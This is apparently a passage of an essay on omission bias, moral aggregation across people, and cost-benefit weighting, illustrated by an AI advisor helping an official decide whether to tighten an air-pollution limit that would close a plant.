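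The options a report lists could therefore strongly affect the decision on the air limit. Suppose a report compares a limit that would close one plant with a stricter limit that would close two, but leaves out the option of keeping the present limit. An official who reads it may be more willing to close the second plant than they would have been to close the first.

### Mistaken rule or good reason

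Baron thinks the rule against harming others is useful in most situations, because people who set out to harm a few for the sake of many are often wrong about the benefits. But he thinks people also apply the rule when the benefits really do outweigh the harm. As evidence, he notes that the share of people who judge harmful acts worse than harmful omissions has ranged from zero to over 90 percent, depending on the scenario. Many people reason about total consequences in one case and follow the rule in another. The bias in the vaccination problem also largely disappeared when researchers asked people to consider what those affected would want.

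But Baron can call the refusals errors only by assuming that the best decision is the one with the best total consequences. Baron defends this assumption with an argument about what moral advice is for. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be sacrificed for others could give the same answers without error. Rights clearly mattered in some of Baron and Jurney's cases. Of the 30 people who opposed compulsory vaccination despite apparently thinking it beneficial, 90% said that it took away a choice people ought to have. *Protected values and omission bias*, which Baron wrote with a colleague, reports three experiments in which omission bias was stronger in people who thought the value at stake should never be traded off.

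Rights explain the other cases less well. In the follow-up, nobody who gave their own reasons for opposing the petrol tax mentioned a right to burn fuel. It is also unclear whose rights the vaccine with two unknown groups would violate if everyone could improve their own chances by choosing it. A defender of rights could reply that the vaccine would still kill people who would otherwise have lived, and that a government needs their actual consent.

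Distrust of forecasts is another possible reason. Around the time of the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement, Baron asked two groups of students about an imaginary trade agreement that would eliminate 10,000 American jobs and save 11,000. He asked the second group to treat these predictions as certain. Most students supported the agreement, but 31% of the first group and 21% of the second opposed it. Some objected simply that 10,000 people would lose their jobs. One wrote that there was "no guarantee" that the other 11,000 jobs would have been lost without the agreement. Even in the second group, some students would not treat the predictions as certain.

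Baron sees such replies as rationalising a decision already made. That may be right, but in real life the losses from a reform are often easier to predict than the gains. The air limit's effect on the plant's workers follows directly from the plant's closure, whereas the eight deaths depend on an estimate of how toxic the pollutant is. An official who trusts the first figure more than the second has a reason for caution unrelated to a rule against harm. Such uncertainty is a less plausible explanation for the island experiment, because the students saw a definite income for each group.

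People may also object because the losers will get no compensation. The bean growers could have given each wheat grower $1,000 and still been $9,000 better off, but nothing in the offer required them to. Adding compensation to the experiment would not show which explanation is right, because nobody would then be harmed, and people who follow the do-no-harm rule would accept the offer too. Compensation seems less relevant to the vaccine experiments, where some people die without compensation whichever option the participant chooses.

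A government that promises to compensate people harmed by a reform may not pay them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) point out in *Resistance to Reform* that once a reform has passed, the majority who gained from it have an incentive to break the promise. People who expect to be harmed and not compensated have good reason to oppose the reform from the start.

### When people do not know whether they will lose

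Fernandez and Rodrik mainly argue that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority, even if everyone is rational, selfish and indifferent to risk. The following is their simplest example, scaled to 100 voters and put into dollars.

Sixty voters work in a protected industry and 40 in an export industry. Opening the country to trade would gain 60 of them $200 each and cost the other 40 $200 each, for a net gain of $4,000. The winners would be all 40 export workers and 20 of the protected workers, who would move to better jobs. If everyone knew who those 20 were, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

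Now suppose that nobody knows which of the protected workers will be able to move. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing $200, an expected loss of about $67. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40, even though everyone may know that it would have left most voters better off.

Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that makes most voters worse off. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 30 voters would gain $300 each and 70 would lose $67 each. Ten of the winners know who they are. Each of the other 90 voters has a 20-in-90 chance of winning, and so an expected gain of about $15. All 100 vote in favour, but the 70 who lose can later vote to repeal the reform. When voters reject a reform that would have helped most of them, nobody finds out who would have won, so they have no reason to change their minds. Over time, this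 difference favours the existing policy.

The argument may help explain why business owners in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their countries to trade but became strong supporters after authoritarian governments did so anyway. However, a later comment, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that after a reform, people move into the activities it rewards and may then vote to keep a policy they would have rejected had they known its effects.

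Most of Baron's designs exclude this explanation:

- On the island, the president is not a farmer and knows exactly what each group will earn.
- In the vaccine and AIDS experiments with unknown groups, nobody knows who will lose, but everyone's own chances improve. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters would all be in favour.
- In Ritov and Baron's vaccination problem, any vaccine with a risk below 10 in 10,000 is the better bet for the child, so a parent concerned only with the child's chances would accept it.

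The petrol-tax study does not rule out self-interest. A voter could believe that the tax would do more good than harm overall and still expect to lose from it personally, like the 60 protected workers. Few people gave self-interest as their reason for opposing the tax (9% in the follow-up), although people may be reluctant to admit it.

Fernandez and Rodrik's argument also applies to the version of the air-limit example in which one of ten plants must close. Each of the 4,000 workers then has an expected loss of $20,000, which a tiny reduction in the risk of death is unlikely to offset. All 4,000 therefore have a reason to oppose the limit, although only 400 will lose their jobs. An official who judges the size of the harm by the number of protesters could overestimate it tenfold.

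### Responding to a reluctant official

An official who hesitates to close the plant might be applying the do-no-harm rule without thinking. They might also doubt the estimate of eight deaths, expect the workers to get no compensation, or believe on reflection that the government has no right to take people's livelihoods. The advisor usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies, so it has no grounds for calling the reluctance a bias.

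If the official doubts the forecast, an AI advisor can give a range for the number of deaths and explain the evidence behind it. If the official is worried about compensation, the advisor can explain that replacing the workers' lost earnings in full would cost $40 per resident, and say whether any law would guarantee the payments. If the official objects on principle, this information may not matter, and the advisor can ask whether the objection would still hold if the limit prevented 80 deaths or 800.

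The advisor should also describe the effects of keeping the present limit as fully as the effects of changing it. People in these experiments often treated doing nothing as the harmless option, and an AI model may do the same. A summary that lists only the new limit's effects makes it easy to forget that about eight people can be expected to die without it.

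## Whether a concentrated loss counts for more morally

An official might accept the estimate of eight deaths and still refuse to close the plant. Whether that is a mistake depends on a long dispute in moral philosophy about *aggregation*, which means adding up gains and losses across people to compare options. If a large loss to one person matters no more than an equal total spread over many, the official has weighed the two sides wrongly, and an AI advisor may say so. If a concentrated loss matters more, an advisor that calls the refusal a mistake is replacing a defensible moral view with its own.

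### Full aggregation

People who accept full aggregation believe that everyone's welfare matters equally, that we can compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, and that the best option is the one with the best total. It follows that enough small harms can outweigh any large one.

In the air-limit example, 50 workers would lose their earnings for each death prevented. Someone who accepts full aggregation therefore has to decide whether one death is worse than 50 people losing $200,000 each. On this view, the fact that the workers are known and their losses are certain makes no difference.

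Concentration can still matter indirectly, because a dollar usually matters more to people the less they have left. A fitter who loses $200,000 may lose a house, while 5,000 residents who pay $40 each may hardly notice. Losing $80 million probably does more harm when the loss is divided among 400 workers than among 2 million residents. A measure of total welfare would reflect this difference, but a dollar total would do so only if an economist applied distributional weights.

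Many people reject full aggregation because of cases like one in Dougherty (2013), *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. A rescuer has enough fuel to reach only one of two islands. On one island she can save Jones's life, and on the other she can cure a billion people's headaches. Most people think she should save Jones, no matter how many headaches she could cure instead. Full aggregation implies that some number of headaches would outweigh his life.

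### Taurek's denial that numbers count

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek defended the opposite extreme. Suppose someone can save either one stranger, David, or five others. Taurek thought there was no duty to save the five. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restated Taurek's reasoning as a series of short arguments, including this one:

1. If the choice were David's, he would be permitted to save himself rather than the five.
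2. If David is permitted to do this, so is anyone else.
3. So nobody else has a duty to save the five.

Parfit rejects the second step. David may put his life first because it is his own, but a stranger who saves David does not have that reason. Similarly, a worker may campaign against the air limit to protect their own job, but that does not permit the official to put the worker's job first.

Taurek also denied that different people's pains add up to anything, because nobody feels the total. Parfit replied that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, even though the person never feels all fifty at once, and that the same is true of fifty headaches in fifty people. Taurek thought that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everybody, and suggested tossing a coin. Parfit answered that more people count for more because each person counts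 for one.

If Taurek were right, eight deaths would be no worse than one, and the advisor would have no moral reason to report totals. Parfit could think of only one other writer who held this view, C. S. Lewis. But Taurek's point that no single person suffers the total harm still influences philosophers who think that numbers count.

### Comparing complaints one person at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, builds on a similar idea. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) sets out a version in which people may complain about a principle only on their own behalf, and a principle fails if somebody's complaint against it is stronger than anyone's complaint against the alternative.

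In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker named Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Each of the millions of viewers can complain only about missing that part of the match, which is trivial next to Jones's pain, so the number of viewers is irrelevant.

This way of thinking supports only some of the resistance to harming a few for the sake of many. In Baron's island experiment, for example, some students spared the wheat growers a small loss and so denied the bean growers a much larger gain. Those students were protecting the people with the smaller complaint.

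Contractualists have trouble with cases where everyone faces the same harm. If a rescuer can save either one person or five, each person's complaint is the same size, so comparing complaints one at a time gives no obvious reason to save the five.

### Adding up only comparable claims

Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep both the duty to save five rather than one and the duty to save Jones. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, summarise the best-known version, by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve:

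- Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
- Two claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
- A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
- The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

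On this view, saving a thousand people from paraplegia can outweigh saving one person from death, but preventing any number of mild migraines cannot.

Voorhoeve bases the line between relevant and irrelevant claims on what people may do for themselves. A person may refuse to lose both legs to save a stranger's life, so losing both legs is relevant when weighed against a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild migraine, so a mild migraine is irrelevant.

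The same test turns the air-limit example into a question that an official can answer. May a person keep $200,000 rather than spend it on saving a stranger's life? If so, the workers' losses are relevant to death, and the official has to weigh 50 of them against each death, as under full aggregation. If not, their losses drop out, and the official should tighten the limit whether 400 workers would lose their jobs or 400,000. (This treats the eight deaths as if they were certain to happen to particular people, which is the assumption that causes most of the trouble below.)

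In three experiments with 383 participants in total, Kneer and Viehoff found that lay people widely share the judgements behind partial aggregation. But participants' views about when they may favour themselves did not significantly correlate with their views about which claims are relevant, so Voorhoeve's explanation may not be why most people draw the line where they do.

Critics complain that partial aggregation is too vague for policy, because nobody has said exactly which harms are relevant to which or how many of one outweigh another. It can also give strange results when people in the same group face different harms. Suppose it only just favours saving ten people from severe impairment over saving one person from death. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion people with the same impairment to the other side. The billion people's claims are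 irrelevant because they compete with a death, but the one added person's claim counts because it competes only with severe impairments. That one claim may tip the decision, so that the side that gained a billion people loses. Defenders have proposed more complicated versions to deal with such cases.

### Priority for the worse off

Someone who would save Jones from a great harm might care less about the size of the harm than about how badly off he would end up. Parfit suggests testing this with a case in which one person with arthritis is about to go blind and many blind people are about to develop arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone we do not help will end up both blind and arthritic, so the single person would be no worse off than any of the others. Someone who would save Jones but help the many here was probably giving priority to the worst off in Jones's case.

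The priority view is a less absolute form of this idea. It holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is. In *Welfarism, Equity, and the Choice Between Statistical and Identified Victims*, Adler (2015) considers the choice between the two kinds of victim in terms of equity.

In the air-limit example, it is not obvious which side includes the worse-off people. Parfit argues that we should judge how well off people are over their whole lives, not at the moment. By that standard, a resident who dies of pollution at 30 has probably had a worse life than a fitter who loses $200,000, but a resident who dies at 88 after a comfortable retirement may not have. An official who gives priority to the worse off therefore needs to know the likely ages of the people who would die and how poor the workers are.

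Supporters of the priority view also disagree about how to treat risk. In an example from Stefánsson, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob does better. One option gives the winner a welfare of 60 and the loser 39, and the other gives the winner 70 and the loser 30. The 70–30 option gives each of them a higher expected welfare (50 rather than 49.5), so someone who gives priority to people with worse prospects prefers it. Someone who gives priority to people who end up worse off will probably prefer the 60–39 option, because one of the two is certain to lose, and the loser gets 39 instead of 30.

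### Before and after the deaths

Contractualists face the same choice. They can judge a person's complaint *ex ante*, by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what happens to them. In the air-limit example, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante method. Under this method, a resident can complain only about a 4 in a million risk of death, while each worker can complain about a certain loss of $200,000. The resident's complaint is stronger only if death is more than 250,000 times as bad as losing $200,000. Few people behave as if it were, so the workers have the stronger complaint, and the official should keep the present limit. Because the method compares one person with another, the conclusion would be the same if the region had 2 billion residents and the new limit would prevent 8,000 deaths.

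On the ex post method, somebody is almost certain to die if the limit stays as it is, and a person who dies has a much stronger complaint than a person who loses $200,000. The official should therefore tighten the limit, even if that would close a hundred plants. Neither method, used alone, accounts for the totals.

A common argument for the ex ante method uses the example of a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination may be in every child's interest, but some children will almost certainly die of it, and on the ex post method their complaints seem to rule it out. Most public policies have victims of this kind. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma in which ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks that most policies create, but counting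 only expected outcomes makes it unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, objects to the ex ante method. He argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by the much smaller chance that a particular person will. Steuwer retells one of Otsuka's cases, in which a government must divert a hazard either to Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or to California, where exactly one of 40 million people will die. The victim has a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace. On Frick's method, each Californian has a trivial complaint and Bob Johnson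 has a serious one, so the government should let the Californian die. Otsuka thinks this is wrong because the person who will die is as real as Bob Johnson, and the government's ignorance of their name does not make their death less bad.

Steuwer agrees about this case, but only because the victim's fate is already settled. If a truly random process would pick the victim, nobody faces more than a tiny risk when the government decides, and Steuwer would then accept the danger to California. The official's decision on the air limit could therefore depend on whether biology already determines who will fall ill. If eight residents already have lungs that the pollutant will destroy, each of them has a complaint against near-certain death, but nobody has that complaint if chance will determine who falls ill.

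Steuwer also argues that the ex post method can neglect statistical victims. Imagine that the air-limit pollutant is almost certainly harmless but has a 4-in-a-million chance of killing all 2 million residents. The expected number of deaths is still eight. But the chance that anyone at all will die is now only 4 in a million, so even a contractualist who discounts complaints in Otsuka's way could side with the workers. (Otsuka himself might not, because he thinks the expected number of victims matters.)

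Other philosophers have tried to revise one of the methods or combine them. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) rejects Frick's argument for giving priority to identified people and recommends an amended ex post approach. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

### One hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

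Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, tests these views on a case called Deaths vs Risks of Death. One hundred Texans will certainly die unless someone helps them. There is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all die. A rescuer can save the Texans or remove the danger to New York, but not both. Removing the danger would save 800 people in expectation, though it would probably save nobody. The rescuer knows everyone in both groups by name, so the case separates how concentrated the risk is from whether the potential victims are identified.

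Someone who accepts full aggregation saves the New Yorkers. The ex ante method puts the Texans first, because each New Yorker's complaint is tiny. Most ex post views also favour the Texans, because there is only a small chance that any New Yorker will die.

Francis accepts partial aggregation but argues for saving the New Yorkers. He first considers a different case, in which we can save either one Californian from certain death or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from the 8 million New Yorkers. Francis thinks we should obviously save the 800. Since each New Yorker faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk, he concludes that a claim against a risk that small must be relevant even when it competes with a claim against certain death. He also argues that whether a person's claim is relevant cannot depend on how many other people share it, or on whether they would all die together. If so, the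 New Yorkers' claims are just as relevant when they compete with those of the Texans, and 800 expected deaths outweigh 100.

Some philosophers reject the starting point. Steuwer, for example, thinks saving Ted is defensible if the lottery is truly random. An ex post contractualist is more likely to reject the claim that relevance cannot depend on how many others share the risk. Francis defends that claim with another lottery. Bill has a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of death, and we can remove it only by letting 99 million people suffer broken fingers. Clearly we should prevent the broken fingers. If 99 million people each hold a ticket like Bill's, someone will almost certainly die, and on the ex post method the broken fingers no longer count. But no individual faces a greater risk than Bill did, so Francis would still prevent the broken fingers. Many people will find this hard to accept.

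Under Francis's view, the official considering the air limit must again compare the totals and decide whether a death is worse than 50 workers' losses. A resident's claim is relevant because the resident might die, and a worker's claim is relevant because no single resident faces a large enough risk to exclude it.

The case of the trapped miner is closer, because rescuing him and making the mine safer for the 100 others would save about the same number of lives in expectation. On the ex ante method, the trapped miner clearly has the strongest complaint. On the ex post method, who has the strongest complaint depends on the details of the case. If the others face independent risks of about 1 percent each, and the safety work would remove those risks entirely, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would die without it, and a complaint discounted to 63 percent is weaker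 than the trapped miner's.

| View | Air limit | Texans or New Yorkers | Trapped miner or safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Depends on whether a death is worse than 50 workers' losses | New Yorkers | About equal |
| Ex ante contractualism | Keep the present limit | Texans | Trapped miner |
| Ex post contractualism | Tighten the limit | Texans, in most versions | Trapped miner, if complaints are discounted by the chance that someone dies |
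| Francis's partial aggregation | Depends on whether a death is worse than 50 workers' losses | New Yorkers | About equal |

Suppose the safety money would cut the risk of death for 10 million miners by 10 percentage points each, saving a million lives in expectation. Comparing ex ante complaints one at a time would still favour the trapped miner. Frick avoids this result by treating individual complaints as one moral reason among several and letting total welfare override them when enough lives are at stake. Stefánsson objects that Frick offers no principled way to weigh the two kinds of reason. Francis adds that if welfare-based reasons can already give the right answers, comparing complaints separately is unnecessary.

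### From small risks to large totals

Dougherty argues that two beliefs most people hold are inconsistent. The first is that we should always save someone's life rather than cure many people's headaches. The second is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, as we do when we drive a friend to the airport.

In his example, a person has swallowed poison and will get a headache and die without an antidote. The Reliable Antidote is certain to save the person's life but does nothing for the headache. The Chancy Antidote almost certainly cures both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. In shortened form, the argument runs:

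1. You may give one person the Chancy Antidote.
2. If you may give it to one person, you may give it to any number of people in turn.
3. If you give it to enough people, it is almost certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
4. So you may make it almost certain that 999,999,999 people lose their headaches for each person who dies.
5. If it is wrong to bring about some distribution of benefits and harms, it is wrong to make that distribution almost certain.
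6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save a life.

A similar argument applies to the version of the air-limit example in which the plant can clean up for $80 million and pass on the cost. A resident might reasonably accept a 4-in-a-million risk of death to save $40. If all 2 million residents do so, about eight will die and the others will each save $40. Anyone who thinks no number of $40 savings could justify eight deaths has to explain where this reasoning goes wrong.

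People who accept full aggregation can accept every step of the argument and give up the belief that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Anyone who rejects the first step instead must also stop offering friends lifts, raw fish and kisses, because these all carry a tiny risk of death.

Parfit would probably reject the second step, since he later wrote that we should not ignore a very small chance when we take it a very large number of times. An ex post contractualist has a similar reason to reject it. Dougherty replies with the example of someone who leaves home and wonders whether the gas is still on. Whether to go back on Tuesday depends only on that day's risk and inconvenience, not on what the person did last week. If the risk is worth taking once, it is worth taking every time, as long as the risks are independent.

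An ex ante contractualist can allow the repeated risks because each person benefits in expectation, and still insist on saving Jones, who would not benefit in expectation from being left unaided. This means denying the fifth step, because it matters how the distribution comes about. Dougherty answers with a case in which a billion people have swallowed the poison. We can make a billion doses of a medicine that saves lives but does not cure headaches, or one dose fewer of a medicine that does both, and choose at random who goes without. The second medicine gives everyone slightly better prospects, but Dougherty thinks it would be wrong to choose it. He does not say which belief we should give up, and suspects that our intuitions may be unreliable both about a billion people and about one-in-a-billion risks.

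The ex ante defence is weaker in the original air-limit example because the residents bear the risk, while most of the benefit of keeping the present limit goes to the workers. The argument that people take such risks every day is stronger against charging every resident $40 than against closing the plant.

### Whether being identified matters in itself

Some of these views favour a person who faces a large, certain loss, whoever that person is. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, argues that it makes no further moral difference whether the decision-maker can identify that person.

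Żuradzki's main example, adapted from Frick, involves a million children who will all die without a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg paralysed. The other has a 99.9 percent chance of curing each child completely, but about 1,000 will die because it fails. On the ex ante method, we should choose the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. But if we know which 1,000 children have a gene that makes it fail, those children have an overwhelming complaint against its use, and we should choose the vaccine that paralyses one leg.

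If the gene exists but nobody has tested for it, Frick's answer depends on whether a test would be simple and free or extremely expensive. Żuradzki doubts that the price of a test could settle the question. A cheap blood test that identified the eight vulnerable residents would likewise reverse the ex ante conclusion about the air limit, although the same eight people would die without the limit, with or without the test.

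Żuradzki also asks what identifying someone involves. A surname, an identity number or a genotype seems too trivial a reason to help one person rather than another, especially for a public official. But an official who followed the ex ante method would sometimes save fewer people because of such information.

Two other defences of giving priority to identified people are not much stronger. The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that it is unfair for one person to bear a concentrated risk. Żuradzki replies with a case in which five men will all die without help. We can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but we don't know in advance which of the four it would be. If chances are goods that we should share fairly, we should give each of the four a one-in-four chance and let Anthony die. Caspar Hare argues for concentrating benefits and spreading harms, but he also says that our duty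 to help two statistical people is stronger than our duty to help one identified person. His argument therefore favours the identified person at most when the options are otherwise equal.

Stefánsson probably has the best reply, which does not depend on identity. On this view, an increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more the lower that chance is. As an invented example, suppose the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Rescuing the trapped miner raises one chance from 0 to 100 percent and adds a value of 1. Raising 100 other miners' chances from 98 to 99 percent adds only about 0.5 in total, although it saves as many lives in expectation. Raising 10 million miners' chances from 89 to 99 percent adds more than 500,000. A single principle thus explains why the trapped miner gets some priority, but not unlimited priority.

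This also makes the example of the five men much less persuasive. All five would die without help, so they all count as identified on Stefánsson's definition, which depends on risk, not names. Spreading chances among four of them does not neglect the person in greatest danger.

The reply has an implication that some readers will find hard to believe, as Stefánsson accepts. Stefánsson discusses an example by Nir Eyal, set during the bombing of a British city, in which someone can pay to switch off a streetlamp that is attracting bombers to one house. The bombs will then hit some other house. On Stefánsson's view, there is a moral reason to pay because it evens out people's chances, although it saves nobody in expectation.

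The reply also offers little support for giving the plant workers' losses extra weight because they are certain. Stefánsson defends the reply for survival and perhaps for comparable goods such as avoiding paralysis, but leaves open whether chances of income should count in the ordinary way. Anyone who favors the extra weight needs a different argument, such as Frick's.

### What an advisor can state without taking sides

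Almost everyone in this debate agrees that equal and certain harms are worse when more people suffer them. Taurek is the main exception. Everyone also needs to know how much each person stands to lose, either to add up the losses or to compare them. An advisor that reports both the total and the loss per person therefore does not favour any of the main positions.

Most people who defend giving priority to identified people accept some limit to it. Frick, Daniels, Hare and Stefánsson would all let one identified person die if that saved enough statistical people. An advisor can safely tell an official that few philosophers would give one identified person priority over any number of statistical people.

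These views give weight to the size of a person's loss, how likely it is, whether it is already settled who will suffer it, or how badly off the person is. Hardly any give weight to a victim's photograph or life story. One exception is Michael Slote, who argues that we may spend more on identified people because empathy responds more strongly to what is present and definite.

The advisor cannot say, without taking sides, whether the workers' large individual losses should outweigh the residents' eight expected deaths. It can tell the official that comparing people's prospects one at a time favours the workers, while comparing their final outcomes favours the residents. It can add that summing all the losses requires judging whether a death is worse than 50 losses of $200,000. It can also give the facts that are decisive on some of the views, such as the victims' likely ages and whether a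 test could identify who is vulnerable.

The advisor may still correct mistakes, such as when an official says that nobody will die because each resident's risk is only 4 in a million. But an official who says that no resident's risk is large enough to justify taking away a worker's livelihood has not misunderstood the figures.

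## How cost-benefit analysis treats winners and losers

Governments have to set pollution limits even though philosophers disagree about aggregation. Many rely on cost-benefit analysis, which converts gains and losses into money and compares the totals. An AI model advising on the air limit would probably start from such an analysis or produce one itself. With the figures used here, the analysis narrowly favours the limit, but several choices that aren't visible in the final total could reverse that result.

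### The compensation test

A policy that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. Hardly anyone objects to Pareto improvements, but few real policies qualify. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser test, based on hypothetical payments that nobody is required to make. In Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In Hicks's version, it passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

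Suppose each resident values the extra safety from the air limit at $48. The residents could fully replace the workers' lost earnings by paying $40 each, and each would still be $8 better off, so the limit passes Kaldor's test. It also passes Hicks's test, because the workers would offer at most $40 per resident to keep the plant open, and the residents would refuse.

The test appeals to economists because it seems to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. The analyst only needs to know how much money people would pay or accept. But a dollar then counts the same whoever loses it, so the total doesn't show how concentrated the harm is.

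### The price of eight deaths

To compare deaths with earnings, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, the money value of small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay an average of $10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of them will pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Economists estimate the figure from surveys and from everyday choices, such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car.

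For the air limit, assume a value of $12 million, which is close to what US agencies have used in recent years:

- Each resident's benefit is $12 million × 4 in a million, or $48.
- The total benefit is $48 × 2 million residents, or $96 million. This equals 8 deaths at $12 million each.
- The workers' loss is 400 × $200,000, or $80 million.
- The net benefit is $16 million.

This margin is small. The limit would fail the cost-benefit test if the value of a statistical life were below $10 million, or if the limit prevented fewer than about 6.7 expected deaths.

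It could also fail because of discounting, which gives later benefits less weight than immediate ones. Suppose the limit prevents the deaths at an even rate over the ten years, and the $200,000 is already discounted. The benefit is then worth about $82 million at a discount rate of 3 percent and $67 million at 7 percent, both of which US agencies commonly use.

### Extra weight for the workers' losses

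An official may think that a dollar lost by a worker matters more than a dollar gained by a resident. The *break-even weight* is the weight on the workers' losses at which they equal the residents' gains, here 96 ÷ 80, or 1.2. Anyone who thinks a dollar lost by the workers matters more than $1.20 gained by the residents should reject the limit. An advisor can report this figure without knowing the right weight, and the official can then decide whether 1.2 seems high or low.

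Economists also have a formula for setting the weight. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains the reasoning behind it, which is that an additional dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A group's *distributional weight* is:

weight = (reference income ÷ group income)^elasticity

The reference income is usually an average or median for the whole population. The elasticity measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At an elasticity of 0, every dollar counts the same. At 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and at 1.4 it counts about 2.6 times as much.

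Suppose the workers earn $60,000 a year and the reference income is $75,000. With an elasticity of 1.4, the weight is 1.25^1.4, or about 1.37. The workers' loss then counts as about $109 million, and the limit fails.

| Elasticity | Weight on the workers' losses | Weighted loss | Verdict on a $96 million benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $80 million | Passes |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | $96 million | About even |
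| 1.0 | 1.25 | $100 million | Fails |
| 1.4 | 1.37 | $109 million | Fails |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | $112 million | Fails |

The limit fails at elasticities of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, the British estimates listed in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, and at 1.4, the value used in US guidance issued in 2023.

The workers' income matters more. At an elasticity of 1.4, the limit would pass if they earned more than about $66,000. Many industrial plants pay better than other local employers. If this one paid $90,000, the weight would be 0.77 and the loss would count as $62 million. Distributional weights can therefore make the workers' losses count for less, which may surprise an official who wants to protect them because each would lose so much.

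This can happen because the standard formula sets weights by a group's income, not by how much each member loses. Workers on $60,000 get the same weight whether they lose $40 or $200,000. To account for concentration, an analyst has to give each further dollar lost more weight than the one before, because it hurts more. Suppose each worker loses $10,000 a year for twenty years, living on $50,000 instead of $60,000. At an elasticity of 1.4, the average weight over the whole loss is about 1.55, and the workers' loss counts as $124 million.

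Some economists oppose putting weights into the total. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a weighted total mixes up whether a regulation is efficient with the separate question of whether its effects are fairly distributed. Cordes would show the unweighted result first, describe separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to decision-makers. Cordes also argues that the assumption behind the weights is based more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, especially for comparisons between different people.

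The unweighted total also involves a value judgment, however, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1. An official who sees only "net benefit $16 million" cannot tell that this judgment was made. Reporting the break-even weight next to the unweighted total would address most of Cordes's concerns, because it keeps the two questions separate and leaves the decision to the official.

### Weights and a uniform value of life

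Richer people will pay more for safety because they have more to lose by dying and each dollar matters less to them (Hammitt and Treich, 2007, *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*). Strictly applied, the compensation test would therefore value a rich resident's life more highly than a poor one's. Government agencies generally avoid this by using the same value for everyone in the population.

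If an analyst also applies distributional weights to that uniform value, preventing a lower earner's death counts for more than preventing a higher earner's. At an elasticity of 1.4, it would count as $16.4 million for someone who earns $60,000 and $4.5 million for someone who earns $150,000. Few officials would want to defend a report that valued residents' lives so differently, by a factor of 3.6.

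The weights make more sense when applied to what each person would pay. If willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same elasticity as the weights fall, the two cancel, and everyone's life has the same weighted value. In that case, a uniform value of life already includes distributional weights, and the analyst should weight only the money. The calculation that gave $109 million against $96 million did this by weighting the workers' earnings but not the value of the eight lives.

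An analyst could instead treat the $48 as money that the residents would actually pay. If the residents earn $60,000 on average, like the workers, both sides get a weight of 1.37, and the limit passes because its benefits of $131 million exceed its costs of $109 million. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst also applies weights to the deaths, and a report that uses weights has to disclose this.

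A uniform value can also harm poor people if they have to pay for their own safety. If the plant in the example cleans up and raises its prices, each resident pays $40. A poor resident who would rather have $40 than the extra safety ends up worse off, although the analysis records a gain of $8.

### When knowing who is at risk changes the result

In 1978 the philosopher John Broome described a paradox about valuing lives. Suppose a construction project will kill one worker, and nobody knows which. Each worker might accept a little extra pay for the small risk, and the project would pass a cost-benefit test. If everyone knew who would die, that worker might refuse any sum, and the project would fail. If everyone will learn the name tomorrow, the project is acceptable today but will be infinitely wrong tomorrow.

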